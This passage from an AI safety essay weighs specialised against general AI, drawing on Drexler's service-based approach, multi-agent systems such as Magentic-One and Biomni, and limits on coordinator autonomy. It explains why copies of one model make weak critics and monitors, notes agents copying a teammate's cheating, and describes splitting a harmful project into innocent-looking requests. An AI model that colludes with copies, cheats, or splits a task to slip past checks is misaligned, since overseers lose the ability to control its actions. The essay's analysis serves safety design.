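Other researchers prefer specialized AI because they expect it to perform better. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the machine learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. They think even people are less general than they seem. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a program running on an ordinary computer can easily beat him.

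They give several reasons to specialise. Any system has limited resources, so effort spent on one task is unavailable for another. Training on unrelated tasks can make a model worse at each of them. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method is best for every possible problem.

The theorem is weaker support than it sounds, because "every possible problem" includes vast numbers of meaningless ones. The problems people care about have a lot in common, and a model that has learned language and arithmetic can use both almost everywhere. AlphaFold supports the paper's argument, but the general-purpose models that proved theorems in 2026 are evidence against it. Goldfeder and colleagues partly allow for this, saying that a general model might match a specialist if it developed specialised parts inside itself.

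Building a language model out of many "experts" wouldn't make it easier to confine. The experts tend to specialise in odd features of wording and meaning rather than in jobs such as medicine or law, and the model as a whole can still do all of those jobs.

The goal Goldfeder and colleagues propose is also far from narrow. They want AI that can learn to outperform people at anything people do, and to do useful tasks that people can't, and they would measure it by how fast it learns. A system like that might only fold proteins at first, then learn within days to write computer viruses if someone gave it that job. They leave open what counts as "useful", so somebody would still have to judge which tasks are worth learning.

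### One model in many roles

*Beyond Monoliths* (2025) compares using one general model for everything to asking a family doctor to perform brain surgery. But in many systems with several agents, including Microsoft's diagnostic panel, one general model plays all the specialists. In the standard version of Magentic-One, an earlier Microsoft system, one agent directs others that browse the web, read files, write code and run commands. GPT-4o plays every role that needs a language model.

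Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford, is closer to what Drexler had in mind in 2019. As Drexler describes it, a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Many of these parts are narrow, although some contain language models of their own. The model that directs them, however, is a general one.

Dividing one model into roles still has some use, because developers can give each role different permissions. A copy that can only read trial results can't order chemicals, even if it can identify the right ones. This is a kind of narrow capability, but it depends on setting the permissions correctly, and the AI incidents of 2026 showed how easily people get them wrong.

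Using the same model in every role also weakens the checks. Suppose a critic misses 10 percent of dangerous plans. If three critics make their mistakes independently, only 0.1 percent of dangerous plans get past all three. If the critics are copies that all miss the same plans, 10 percent still get through. The figure for real copies would probably be somewhere in between, since different instructions can lead them to notice different things.

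Drexler also relies on differences between systems to prevent collusion. He would train them differently, limit how they communicate, and give them opposing jobs as competitors, critics and monitors. Copies of one model can have opposing jobs, but they all share the same training. They may also pick up bad habits from each other, as the agents in Vaid's experiments did when they saw a teammate cheat.

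### Who divides the work?

Splitting a goal among services requires a way to assign each task. In 2019, Drexler suggested using a neural network to represent each task and each service as a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions. Each new task goes to the nearest service. A request to translate a label would land close to the translation service, and the program that sent it there would need very little information about translation.

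The goal "make a vaccine" would not closely match any service. Someone has to divide it into tasks that can be matched, notice when two results conflict, and change the plan when a trial fails. If people do all of this, they may become the bottleneck. If an AI does it, that AI has to understand biology, laboratories, money and the people involved, so the coordinator would have the generality that the services were supposed to avoid.

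Drexler thinks a coordinator needs to know which questions to ask more than it needs to know the answers. Developers could therefore filter what it learns and let it call on other systems for the rest. But asking good questions can require a lot of knowledge, as the diagnostic panel's question about hand sanitiser did. Drexler also warns that a coordinator could have few abilities of its own and still direct enormous resources.

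Some researchers describe AI as most dangerous when it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. They propose that no system should have a high level of all three. AlphaFold is highly capable at its task but has little generality or autonomy. A chatbot that only answers questions can be general and intelligent but have little autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy but little generality or intelligence.

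By this standard, the worrying part of the system is a coordinator that can spend money and give orders without approval. The natural way to limit its autonomy is to have it propose how to divide the work and require people to approve the plan. It is still unclear whether AIs with such limits would be reliable enough, or good enough to compete with AIs that have none. For example, a company whose coordinator waits overnight for approval may lose to a competitor that lets its coordinator act immediately.

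The rule also applies to one system at a time. A general adviser with no autonomy, a highly intelligent design tool and a simple program that carries out orders would each pass. If someone feeds each one's output into the next, the combination may have all three properties.

### When small footprints add up

The same problem arises with value footprints. Suppose 300 services each arrange a vaccine trial, and each orders half a percent of the world's supply of glass vials. Together the orders come to 150 percent of the supply, and hospitals run out of vials for ordinary medicines. An impact penalty on each service might never take effect, because each order on its own makes little difference.

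Sometimes the combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate effects. In Armstrong and Levinstein's asteroid example, two AIs each supply half of the coordinates. Either half alone changes almost nothing, but together they save the Earth. Someone with worse intentions could use the same method to divide a harmful project into requests that all look innocent.

Services may also behave like an agent when people connect them. A company can pursue profit for a century even though each employee does a limited job for limited hours. Drexler acknowledges that groups of services might develop such risky behaviour without anyone intending it, and he calls for more research on preventing it. He also thinks some people are likely to deliberately build systems to make as much money as possible.

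A successful vaccine would have very large effects even if nothing went wrong. It would save many lives and affect schools, travel and elections. Most people would welcome this, but somebody has to look at the whole project to decide whether it is worth doing. The service that predicts protein shapes can't do that, and neither can the people who supervise only that service.

Drexler suggests helping those who look at the whole project by training AI models to predict what people would approve of, using news, history, fiction, law and advice columns. Such a model could warn a health ministry about the vials before the hospitals ran out. It would need to know something about nearly everything people care about, and proponents of the narrow-task reply hoped an AI could do without that knowledge. But the model would only make predictions, which the ministry could ignore.
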